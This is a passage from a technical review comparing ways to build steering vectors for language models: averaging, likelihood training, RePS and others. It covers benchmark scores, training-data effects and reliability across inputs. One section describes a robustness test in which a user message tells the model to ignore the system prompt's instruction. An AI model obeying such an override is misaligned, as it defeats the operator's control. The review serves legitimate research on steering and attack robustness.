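The two responses in a matched pair can differ in more than the target concept. In one RePS training pair, the instruction asks for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling. The target response is a paragraph of florid prose that compares one house to chips on a roulette table, while the neutral response is a plain list of ten names. Training on this pair rewards gambling terms, but also prose over lists and GPT-4o-mini's style over Gemma's. If many pairs differ in these ways, training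 can lower the loss by learning a vector that changes format and style. Xenos and colleagues note that systematic differences in style, formatting or length can also remain after averaging over pairs.

Yang and colleagues removed one of these differences, authorship, when they rebuilt AxBench's training data. They had a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both responses to each instruction, again with 72 pairs per concept. Authorship should then largely cancel in a difference-in-means vector and stop helping a preference-trained one. A likelihood-trained vector should still learn DeepSeek's habits, because it is trained only on the target responses.

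In *VSPO* (2026), the model to be steered first answers a prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrites that answer in two opposite directions. Both versions have the same source and the same editor, so they should differ in little besides the intended property. The paper averages activations over these pairs, but they would suit preference training equally well. Rewriting needs a property with two clear directions, such as more or less confident, so it can't easily be used for a topic like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no clear opposite.

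### Targets written by the steered model

The steered model can write the target responses itself, which avoids a foreign style. A researcher could prompt it to mention the bridge, save the answers, and then train the vector on them with that instruction removed from the prompt. The model would already assign high probability to most of the wording, so the concept should dominate the gradient.

Wu and colleagues haven't yet explored this for RePS, but they suggest that it might make training converge more smoothly. They did try the reverse, asking an outside model to study where the steered model failed and write extra training examples for those cases. This took considerable computation and brought minimal gains.

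Self-written targets may be of low quality. When AxBench prompts Gemma-2-2B to include a concept, the model's answers get an average overall steering score of only about 0.7 out of 2, so many would make poor targets. A judge model could filter these out, but the remaining answers might cover only the instructions where the concept fits easily.

The closest available experiment concerns averaging. *Genesis Steering* (2026) computes refusal vectors for Tülu-3-8B from seven datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers from each. Three of the datasets were part of the model's fine-tuning data. The steerability score reflects whether a vector can change the model's response at any of the tested strengths. It ranged from 0.924 to 0.990 for vectors from the three fine-tuning datasets and from 0.730 to 0.977 for vectors from the other four.

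This fits the idea that familiar text gives better vectors, but the evidence is weak. The ranges overlap, and the seven datasets differ in many ways besides whether they were in the fine-tuning data. The three datasets also produced strong vectors for a second model, which suggests they may simply be better data. Text a model has trained on also differs from text it wrote. Whether self-written targets improve likelihood-trained or preference-trained vectors remains open.

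### How many examples are enough

For averaging, the effect of sample size follows from a short calculation. As before, let $m$ be the true mean difference between matched activations, and let $T = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d - m \rVert^2$ measure how much individual differences vary around it. With $n$ independent pairs, the estimated vector $\hat v$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v \rVert^2 = \lVert m \rVert^2 + \frac{T}{n}$$

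The second term is noise. If $\lVert m \rVert^2 = 9$ and $T = 90$, ten pairs give an expected squared length of 18, and half of that is noise. With 100 pairs, the expected squared length is 9.9, and 9% of that is noise. So vectors from small samples are longer but less accurate, and a large steering factor amplifies their noise along with the concept.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the number of examples behind their difference-in-means vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and tried steering factors from 1 to 10. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low factors, while vectors from larger ones kept improving as the factor rose. The difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, yet steering improved. Bas and Novak conclude that having more examples matters more than choosing examples that differ as much as possible.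 Their figure for this covers only one persona, a vegan, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other concepts.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same behaviour varied widely between random samples of 5 to 30 examples, but had cosine similarities above 0.99 with samples of 200 to 500. Each dataset has 1,000 examples, so large samples may share some of them, which would make the vectors look more stable than they are. Still, a few hundred pairs seem to be plenty for this kind of data.

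More data reduces only the random part of the error. If 90% of the texts with the concept share a topic that the negatives lack, averaging over 10,000 of them gives a precise estimate of a vector that mixes the concept with the topic.

Trained vectors are less consistent in how much data they need. AxBench varied the training set from 6 to 144 examples for ReFT-r1, which trains a vector with the language-modelling objective while also training a concept detector. More data helped at the earlier layers, but performance eventually levelled off. These results are averaged over three random seeds but cover only ten concepts. In SwordBench's image experiments, methods based on averaging levelled off early, while methods based on optimisation kept improving up to the maximum of 500 examples.

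At the other extreme, a single example sometimes works. On the first Gemini 1.5 model, BiPO gained 10.5 points from one TruthfulQA question, though other random seeds gave about 7. Accuracy on three other benchmarks changed by no more than 1 point. On the next version of the model, BiPO's gain disappeared, while LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples. One example can only work this well if the change it produces also helps with most other questions, as learning a simple pattern in the benchmark's answers would.

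*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) also trains a vector on one example, to reduce hallucinations in models that process images and text. The vector improved results on unseen inputs. But the method searches a large training dataset for the most informative example, so it saves training time but the researcher still has to collect the data.

Yang and colleagues compared the data needs of 23 methods, including difference-in-means, likelihood training and RePS. They measured how much of each method's improvement from the full training set remained with fewer examples, and the methods differed sharply. A ranking based on AxBench's usual 144 examples may therefore not hold for someone who has only ten.

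### Seven prompt formats for averaging

The format of the examples has surprisingly little effect on how well averaging works. Braun and colleagues tested seven formats on 36 behaviours, with 250 training examples each. The formats differed in three ways:

- whether the answer was already in the prompt, as in contrastive activation addition
- whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour
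- whether the prompt included five worked examples

On average, vectors from every format moved the model towards the intended answer, and no format was clearly the best. But vectors from the same questions in two different formats often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

Each vector may combine a shared part, which changes the answer, with a format-specific part that has little effect on it. If two vectors have equal lengths and their format-specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, a similarity of 0.07 means the shared part makes up only 7% of each vector's squared length. Alternatively, different directions may lead to the same answer in different ways. Braun and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

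All of their tests used multiple-choice questions, where a vector only has to change the relative probability of two answers. A format-specific part of the vector that makes no difference there could still affect the style or content of a longer response.

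## Which objective gives stronger control of a concept

In AxBench scores published in January 2025, likelihood training came last of all the steering methods tested. But by May, the same objective scored more than twice as high as averaging in all four Gemma-2 set-ups, after researchers changed how they set the steering factor during training.

### The January 2025 scores

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues reported a mean overall steering score of 0.026 out of 2 for likelihood-trained vectors, compared with 0.239 for averaging. The likelihood-trained vectors also scored lower than directions from sparse autoencoders (0.165), principal components (0.105) and linear classifiers (0.098), none of which takes the later layers into account.

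These results were awkward for the argument that training through the later layers finds better directions. However, one trained vector did much better than averaging. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, had a mean score of 0.543. It combines the language-modelling objective with a concept detector that uses the same vector $w$. The detector's reading at token $i$ is $a_i = \max(h_i \cdot w, 0)$, and training changes the residual stream by

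$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

The sum covers the $k$ tokens with the highest readings. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the other readings. If $k = 2$ and five tokens have readings of 4, 3, 0.5, 0 and 0, every token gets $3.5w$ and the penalty is $0.5\lambda$. The penalty favours a $w$ that gives high readings on only a few tokens. After training, $w$ is used like any other steering vector, by adding the same multiple of it at every token.

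Wu and colleagues suggested that learning detection and steering together may be key to further progress. Their next paper makes this less likely, because likelihood training without a detector outperformed ReFT-r1, which learns both, in every set-up.

### The May 2025 scores

In their RePS paper, Wu and colleagues trained both likelihood and RePS vectors with factor sampling, so that the steering factor varied during training. They also searched for good training settings for each objective. The table combines their scores with the earlier ones:

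| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, January 2025 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.192 |
| Averaging | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Likelihood, May 2025 | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 0.650 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.720 |
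| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |

The new way of training raised the language-modelling objective's mean score by 0.62, while switching from that objective to RePS added 0.07. On this benchmark, the details of training matter far more than the choice between these two objectives.

RePS's lead is small but fairly consistent. Wu and colleagues also used both objectives to train LoRA and LoReFT, a method that learns low-rank edits to the activations of some prompt tokens. Across steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT, and including two larger models, RePS scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons. The comparisons share concepts and training data, so they are not independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

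The larger models, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, were tested on 100 concepts. The likelihood-trained vectors scored 1.219 on the 12B model and 1.228 on the 27B model, while the RePS vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269. Identical runs on the small development set had differed by up to 0.05, and the main experiments used a single random seed, so the gap of 0.011 on the 12B model is too small to show that RePS is better. Wu and colleagues tried seven layers on these models instead of three, and scores differed drastically between layers. They suggest that this more extensive search narrowed the gaps by improving every method.

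### Why the factor matters during training

The January vectors were trained with a fixed factor of 1, so $v$ alone had to supply the full strength of the intervention. This is hard with Adam, the usual optimiser for such vectors, because it rescales gradients so that each entry of $v$ moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. A factor of 10 therefore makes the intervention $\alpha v$ grow ten times as fast.

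In Wu and colleagues' likelihood training on Gemma-2-2B, the intervention can grow much larger with sampled steering factors than with a fixed factor of 1. They trained for six epochs on 72 examples in batches of 12, or 36 steps, while the learning rate fell steadily from 0.04 to zero, averaging 0.02. Each entry of the vector can therefore move by about 36 × 0.02 = 0.72. The vector has 2,304 entries, so its length can grow by at most about 0.72 × √2304, or 35. With a factor of 1, this would also be the limit for the whole intervention. With factors sampled between 2 and 20, which average 11, the limit is about 380.

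Wu and colleagues picked the range of factors so that the product of factor and vector length would be close to the typical length of the residual stream. For their trained vectors, this product ranged from 40 to 600.

A larger factor at test time can lengthen a short vector, but it can't change the direction, which training has fitted to weak interventions. The later layers aren't linear, so the best direction for a weak intervention may not be the best for a strong one. Factor sampling trains the direction at many of the strengths the researcher will use.

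AxBench's testing procedure may have made this mismatch worse. In January, Wu and colleagues multiplied each test factor by the vector's largest reading on a set of texts. For ReFT-r1, that reading is close to the training strength, which is an average of the highest readings. The likelihood-trained vector, however, was trained only at a strength of 1. This difference could explain why ReFT-r1 did so much better, even if the detector itself did not improve the direction.

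The evidence that factor sampling caused the reversal is incomplete. Without factor sampling, scores vary more between training settings, so a researcher is more likely to get a poor vector. But the May experiments also used a new search over learning rates, batch sizes, epochs and dropout. Neither paper reports results on all 500 concepts when only the treatment of the factor changes.

### Training the factor together with the direction

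With factor sampling, the researcher still has to choose a factor for each finished vector, which takes 70 sampled answers per concept on AxBench. Bao and colleagues instead train the factor $\alpha$ and the direction $v$ together and use the trained $\alpha$ at test time. They have to choose a separate learning rate for each, $\eta_\alpha$ and $\eta_v$.

They derive a rule by asking what happens as the model's width $n$, the number of entries in the residual stream, becomes very large. The intervention is $z = \alpha v$, and one training step changes it by

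$$\Delta z = \Delta\alpha\, v + \alpha\, \Delta v + \Delta\alpha\, \Delta v$$

The entries of the residual stream stay at about the same size as $n$ grows. Bao and colleagues require the same of the entries of $z$ and of all three terms in $\Delta z$. If a term grew with $n$, training would become unstable in wide models, and if it shrank, that part of the training would stop mattering. With Adam, $\Delta\alpha$ is about as large as $\eta_\alpha$ and each entry of $\Delta v$ is about as large as $\eta_v$. This leads to three conditions:

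- The last term has size $\eta_\alpha\eta_v$, so this product must stay constant. The two learning rates therefore scale as reciprocals of each other.
- The first term has size $\eta_\alpha$ times an entry of $v$. For this to stay constant, the entries of $v$ must scale like $1/\eta_\alpha$, which is the same as scaling like $\eta_v$. Their starting values must not be on a larger scale than that.
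- By the same reasoning, the middle term requires $\alpha$ to scale like $\eta_\alpha$, and its starting value must not be on a larger scale either.

Bao and colleagues use a common initialisation that gives $v$ random entries of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\eta_v$ scales like $1/\sqrt{n}$, while $\eta_\alpha$ and the initial factor scale like $\sqrt{n}$. For example, entries of 0.02 and a factor of 50 multiply to 1 at a width of 2,500, as do entries of 0.01 and a factor of 100 at a width of 10,000. Moving from the narrower model to the wider one would mean halving $\eta_v$ and doubling $\eta_\alpha$.

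The rule gives only proportions, so the actual values still have to be found by search. On ten concepts per model, the best concept scores came from moderately large initial factors and a higher learning rate for the factor than for the direction. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test the scaling, because Bao and colleagues ran a separate search on each model and kept $\eta_v$ at 0.04 for all three. Each layer of a model needs only one search, and the same settings can then be used for every concept.

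They then compared joint training with factor sampling on 500 concepts for each Gemma-2 model and 100 for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Objective and treatment of the factor | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, sampled | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Likelihood, trained jointly | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Preference, sampled (RePS) | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
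| Preference, trained jointly | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |

Joint training improved likelihood-trained vectors on all three models, even without selecting the best of 14 factors for each concept. It made much less difference to preference-trained vectors and slightly lowered their score on Gemma-2-9B.

As a result, preference training's lead narrowed from 0.093, 0.104 and 0.149 with factor sampling to 0.033, 0.065 and 0.063 with joint training. Part of RePS's original advantage may therefore have come from working better with a badly set factor. Its scaling term could help with this by giving extra weight to target responses to which the unsteered model assigns low probability, but no experiment has tested this.

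The two preference rows also differ in other ways. The joint version leaves out the suppression part of the loss. Its neutral responses come from GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the target responses, whereas Wu and colleagues took theirs from the steered model. Bao and colleagues copied the Gemma-2 scores for factor sampling from the RePS paper, so these differences affect the comparison.

### Suppressing a concept

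A vector that adds a concept might also remove it when subtracted. To test this, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite AlpacaEval instructions to call for the concept, then steered with negative factors. They replaced the concept score with 2 minus the concept score and calculated the harmonic mean as before. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction to avoid the concept.

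| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |

Likelihood training was slightly ahead on all four Gemma-2 set-ups, and RePS was ahead by about 0.1 on both Gemma-3 models. The Gemma-2 result is surprising because only the RePS loss includes a suppression term. RePS may have fallen behind there because the test used a different intervention from training. RePS training removes the vector's direction from the residual stream, but in this test Wu and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the vector from every token.

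Prompting was the best way to suppress a concept when nobody was trying to get around it. To test suppression when someone was, Wu and colleagues trained vectors for 20 rules about form, such as including at least four hashtags or answering only in Spanish. They put an instruction not to follow the rule in the system prompt, and an instruction to ignore the system prompt in the user's message. Simple programs checked whether the answers followed the rule, so this part of the score doesn't depend on a judge model.

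Under this attack, prompting scored 0.427 on the 12B model and 0.275 on the 27B model. Likelihood-trained vectors scored 0.728 and 0.700, and RePS vectors scored 0.870 and 0.734. The larger models tended to be easier to attack through the prompt, probably because they follow the user's instructions more closely. A user's instructions can't counter a vector in the same way, although they can still push the model in the opposite direction.

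The vectors worked well for rules about language, emojis and exclamation marks, and less well for passive voice, past tense and double line breaks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first group differs more from the model's normal output and so provides more training signal. This fits the language-modelling objective, whose gradient gives the most weight to improbable tokens. A double line break is already a likely token in many answers, so it provides little training signal.

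### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale

Prompting also beat RePS at adding concepts in five of the six set-ups. The exception was layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where RePS scored 0.756 and prompting 0.698. On the 12B and 27B models, prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547, about 0.26 and 0.28 higher than RePS.

The prompting baseline is fairly strong because GPT-4o-mini writes a separate prompt for each concept and can include worked examples. But prompting gets only one attempt, while each vector is scored at the best of 14 steering factors. On Gemma-3, Wu and colleagues set the maximum answer length to the value at which prompting scored highest on average, which favours prompting.

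On Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues found a smaller gap between prompting (1.060) and the jointly trained preference vector (0.982). Adding a vector to only a few prompt tokens, instead of every token, raised its score to 1.102.

Fine-tuning does not have a clear advantage over steering vectors on this benchmark. In January 2025, full fine-tuning averaged 0.676 on Gemma-2-2B, though Wu and colleagues could test it on only 20 concepts. LoRA averaged 0.615 and LoReFT 0.741 across the four set-ups. In the May experiments, LoRA trained with RePS did better than the RePS vector on Gemma-2-2B, scoring 0.798 against 0.756 for the layer 10 concepts. LoRA did worse on the Gemma-3 models, scoring 0.950 and 0.982 against the vector's 1.230 and 1.269.

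LoRA can express changes that a fixed vector can't, so its lower scores on larger models probably reflect poor training settings. Wu and colleagues say that a more exhaustive search for training settings might show what LoRA and LoReFT can do. The January scores for likelihood training are another reason not to judge a method by one set of training choices.

### Whether averaging had a fair test

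The same warning may apply to averaging. The RePS paper and Bao and colleagues both compare their new vectors with the January 2025 averaging scores copied from *AxBench*. The averaging vectors came from AxBench's unmatched data, while the new preference-trained vectors had matched pairs. Neither paper reports an averaging score for Gemma-3 or Qwen, so the case against averaging on larger models is an extrapolation.

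The RePS paper also mislabels the copied scores. It lists averaging under the language-modelling objective in its results table and says that every steering method in *AxBench* used that objective, but averaging involves no training. A reader who trusted the label would conclude that training with the language-modelling objective scored both 0.297 and 0.663 in the same set-up, and might attribute the difference to tuning.

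Tuning may also have favoured RePS slightly. For each objective and type of intervention, Wu and colleagues ran 72 training configurations on Gemma-2 and 168 on Gemma-3, and judged them on three concepts. They chose these by training RePS vectors for ten random concepts and keeping the three whose scores best tracked the average across steering factors, so the chosen concepts were typical of how RePS vectors behave.

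Averaging has no learning rate to tune, so some of this inequality is unavoidable. But it still requires choosing which tokens to average, which texts to subtract and which directions to remove. Xenos and colleagues centred a mean-based vector on texts for other concepts, and it scored 0.565 on ten AxBench concepts, well above the published averaging scores. Directions from sparse autoencoders improved similarly. They scored 0.191 on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B in January 2025, but Bao and colleagues list a later score of 0.546 from a study that chose the features more carefully.

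All of these experiments use GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *AxBench* compared its ratings with those of five people, who each rated 30 answers. According to Yang and colleagues, the correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 between one person and another. The judge's ratings therefore matched people's about as well as people's matched each other's, but neither correlation is high. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random disagreement, but not a shared preference for one method's style.

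AxBench's concepts also all come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Bao and colleagues argue that averaging steers broad traits such as sycophancy easily and has trouble mainly with specific content. They rely on separate studies of traits and of specific content, so their argument doesn't show that averaging matches trained vectors on traits. In Cao and colleagues' persona experiments, BiPO gave a wider range of control than averaging, but it does worse than averaging on most of AxBench, so a ranking from one kind of concept may not hold for the other.

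### A rerun on matched pairs

In late 2026, Yang and colleagues avoided several of these problems by running all the methods on their rebuilt training data, the matched pairs written by DeepSeek-V3.2. They steered at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models, with one steering factor per method. The scores below cover 50 text concepts with 20 English instructions each. They are gains in overall steering score over the unsteered model, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores. The random control is a difference-in-means vector computed after shuffling the labels.

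| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | −0.006 | 0.027 |
| Averaging | 0.219 | 0.346 |
| Likelihood | 0.359 | 0.057 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.449 | 0.576 |
| RePS | 0.633 | 0.879 |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.690 |
| Prompting | 0.844 | 1.028 |

RePS gained 2.5 to 3 times as much as averaging, so its lead doesn't depend on unmatched data or on a separate factor for each concept. A different model wrote the training texts, so the lead also doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini grading imitations of its own writing.

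Averaging's gains were close to its January 2025 scores of 0.178 and 0.322 for the same layers. Matching the pairs therefore seems to have helped less than the criticism of the old data suggests, though changes in the concepts and in the choice of factor could have hidden a larger benefit. A wider range of factors probably wouldn't have helped either, since the best values for averaging, 0.8 and 1.2, were well inside the tested range of 0.2 to 5.

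The likelihood scores are harder to interpret. Likelihood training beat averaging on the smaller model but barely beat the random control on the larger one. Yang and colleagues trained RePS with the settings from Wu and colleagues' search. For likelihood training, they used a learning rate of 0.01 for three epochs, but the same search had chosen 0.04 for six epochs on the 2B model and 0.08 for twelve on the 9B model. They also don't list factor sampling among their settings. Their likelihood training was therefore closer to the January 2025 method than to the May 2025 one.

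The training data may also have weakened the likelihood vector. Yang and colleagues list both target and neutral responses as its training data. If the loss covered both, half of the data would have trained the vector to produce text without the concept. Wu and colleagues' language-modelling objective uses only the target responses, so this would be a different objective. None of the four papers uses the same matched pairs to compare averaging with likelihood training that has a sampled or jointly trained factor, which is the comparison that would settle the question.

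Yang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with only 12 pairs per concept and reported mean scores over five random subsets. RePS still scored higher than averaging, by 0.202 to 0.027 on the 2B model and by 0.583 to 0.209 on the 9B model. If the number of epochs stayed the same, RePS had only 36 training steps instead of 216, which would leave its vectors shorter and weaker at the same steering factor. Averaging would not have had this disadvantage, because it has no training steps.

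## Whether the effect holds across inputs and in free generation

The scores compared so far are averages over many inputs, so a vector can have a positive average effect and still fail on many of them. A vector that strengthens a behaviour by 3 points on half of the inputs and weakens it by 1 point on the other half has an average effect of +1, even though it works in the wrong direction half the time.

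### Reversed effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of how steering varies between inputs, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each test question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering factors from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely on that question.

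The slopes varied widely in every dataset, and in several, almost half were negative. For some behaviours, such as myopia, the slopes formed two clusters, as if the vector did different things to two kinds of question.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when the matching answer was A. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, which keeps the letter out of the vector, but the model can still respond to the vector differently depending on the letter. In many datasets, the answer format left much of the variation unexplained.

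The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the difficulty seems to come more from the behaviour or its dataset than from the model.

Tan and colleagues also built vectors from plain questions and tested them on prompts with instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets whose vectors steered well without the instructions tended to steer well with them (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but steering was weaker on average. Transfer was also somewhat worse when the instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is inconvenient because people often want steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

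Across 36 behaviours, Braun and colleagues found reversed effects on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. They counted any drop in the logit difference at a steering factor of 1, however small, so a reversed effect need not change the model's answer. A vector that moved the logits at random would also lower the difference on about half of the questions, so the vectors for the worst datasets may have no consistent effect rather than a reliably reversed one.

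### How one vector can help one input and hurt another

For a short steering vector, the change in the logit difference on input $x$ is approximately

$$\Delta m(x) \approx \alpha\, g(x) \cdot v$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream. The vector is the same for every input, but the gradient is not. The effect is reversed wherever $g(x) \cdot v$ is negative.

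Suppose two questions have gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 2). The difference-in-means vector from the earlier toy example, (3, 1), changes their logit differences by 3 and −1. The vector (1, 3) has the same length but changes them by 1 and 5, so neither effect is reversed. Averaging doesn't use the gradients, so it could find this vector only by luck.

Likelihood training gives more weight to questions where the model favours the target answer less. With only two possible answers, the loss on a question is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the target answer's logit minus the other's, so training weights the gradient of each question's $m$ by $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose two questions start at $m = 0$ and these gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 2). Their weights are equal, so the first update points along (0, 1). A step to $v = (0, 1)$ leaves the first question's $m$ at 0 and raises the second's to 2. The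 weights are then 0.5 and 0.12, so the next update points along (0.38, 0.24), which raises the first question's $m$.

This is a reason to expect fewer reversed effects from trained vectors, at least on their training inputs. But likelihood training gives little weight to questions where the model already favours the desired answer. If a vector lowers $m$ from 4 to 3 on such a question, the weight is only 0.05, so training barely corrects the drop.

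BiPO's loss depends on the change in $m$ rather than its level, so it directly penalises reversed effects. But with $\beta = 0.1$, changes of 3 and −1 get nearly equal weights (0.43 and 0.52). The weights would differ more for full written responses, whose log-likelihoods can change by tens of points.

Some inputs conflict completely. If the gradients for two questions were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any fixed vector that helped one would hurt the other by the same amount, whatever the training objective.

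### Two predictors of reliability

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines two properties of the training activations that might predict which behaviours steer reliably. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference $d_i$ within each of the $n$ training pairs:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

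In the toy example, the differences (3, 2) and (3, 0) have similarities of 0.96 and 0.95 with their mean, so $A$ is about 0.96. If the differences were (3, 2) and (−1, 0), their mean would be (1, 1), with similarities of 0.98 and −0.71. $A$ would then be only 0.14, because the vector points the wrong way for the second pair.

The other predictor is how well the two classes of activations separate along the steering vector, measured by the discriminability index $d'$ that Hundia and colleagues use to choose layers. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of either predictor went with larger average effects and fewer reversed ones. In the best six datasets, 9.5% to 22.5% of effects were reversed, depending on the prompt format, compared with about half in the worst six.

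*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends this result to six newer models and 38 datasets. Its main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. The ratio's correlation with average steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 for individual models. For directional agreement, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.82.

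Vector length could account for part of these correlations. A longer vector has a larger effect at the same steering factor and also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Directional agreement is related to length too, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel and leave a short mean. Length is less likely to explain Braun's result on reversed effects, since for small changes it affects the size of $g(x) \cdot v$ but not its sign.

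Directional agreement can also be misleading when the data change. Braun found that adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences agree more closely, yet no prompt format steered clearly better than the others. Each dataset used one instruction to encourage the behaviour and another to discourage it, so every pair contained the same contrast between instructions. This contrast would raise the agreement even if it had little to do with the behaviour.

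Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A good direction could also exist that averaging misses, but Braun's classifier results are not evidence of one. In the hard datasets, the two classes overlapped along the mean difference, while linear classifiers found directions with little or no overlap. However, Braun fitted these classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each and measured the overlap on the same activations. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the classes, even if the labels are random.

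### Choosing where to steer

In their November 2026 experiments, Hundia and colleagues also tried steering in free generation at only the layer with the highest $d'$. This recovered a median of 89% of the improvement from a full search when the vectors were averaged over all response tokens, but only 33% when they were taken from the last response token.

Hundia and colleagues still used validation data to choose the steering factor, which the index doesn't determine. In free generation, they rejected any factor that made more than three of 32 responses incoherent.

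They also tested whether the same geometry could be used to tell if steering had worked on individual inputs. After steering, they ran the output through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the two training means its activation fell on. They compared this with the actual outcome using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On multiple-choice questions about myopia, corrigibility and hallucination, where $d'$ was roughly 5 to 10, the correlation was at least 0.92. For survival instinct and sycophancy, with $d'$ around 2, it was between −0.07 and 0.30. In free generation, the results were inconsistent even for the same behaviour.

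Steering at the same layer for every input may cause some failures. *Where to Steer* (2026) chooses the layer separately for each input and reports better results than with fixed layers, including in free-form answers to TruthfulQA and a safety dataset. When a vector is unreliable, it may therefore sometimes be better to apply it at a different layer than to retrain it.

### Reliability in free generation

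A free-form answer can fail at any point, so a multiple-choice test, which measures one token, can miss the failure. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* covers 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts and the same 50 prompts for each concept. A judge model labelled an answer a success if it expressed the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently. The study excluded prompt-concept pairs where the unsteered answer already succeeded.

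Difference-in-means vectors succeeded in 16% to 22% of attempts, depending on the model. These figures include many steering factors that were too weak or too strong, so they understate the success rate of a well-chosen factor. They also show that the useful range is narrow. For some concepts, a small increase in the factor changed the output from text that lacked the concept to text that was incoherent. The best range also varied between prompts, though less than between concepts. A single factor can therefore be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another, even if the vector's direction suits both.

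Success rates were only 9% to 12% for concepts about the form of a response, such as using emojis or capital letters, and 21% to 30% for concepts about how the response proceeds, such as asking a clarifying question.

The study also trained a classifier to predict from activations at the first six generated tokens whether steering would succeed, leave out the concept or produce incoherent text. On new concepts, its F1 score was about 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Many failures can therefore be detected early enough to stop the answer and try another steering factor.

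Geometric predictors have done less well in free generation. Bas and Novak compared 50 behaviours in free-form answers from Llama 3.1 8B and found a correlation of −0.045 between the separation of the training activations and the strength of the trait. This doesn't directly contradict Braun, because Bas and Novak measured the raw distance between the two classes without dividing by their spread, and used the final trait score instead of its increase over the unsteered model. Still, predictors that work for multiple choice need a separate test in free generation.

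### From teacher forcing to free generation

Likelihood training has a more specific problem with free generation, because teacher forcing fits the vector to the training text and never to text that the steered model would write.

Suppose that a target response names the Golden Gate Bridge four times. The unsteered model gives the first mention a probability of 0.01, and each later one 0.3, because the earlier text is already about the bridge. Compare two possible vectors:

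| | First mention | Each later mention | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.01 | 0.3 | |
| Vector A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Vector B | 0.01 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

The language-modelling objective scores vector B slightly better. In free generation, though, a model steered with vector B would almost never introduce the bridge at that point, so the high probabilities it gives later mentions would rarely affect the output. With vector A, the model would introduce the bridge 20 times as often as it would unsteered.

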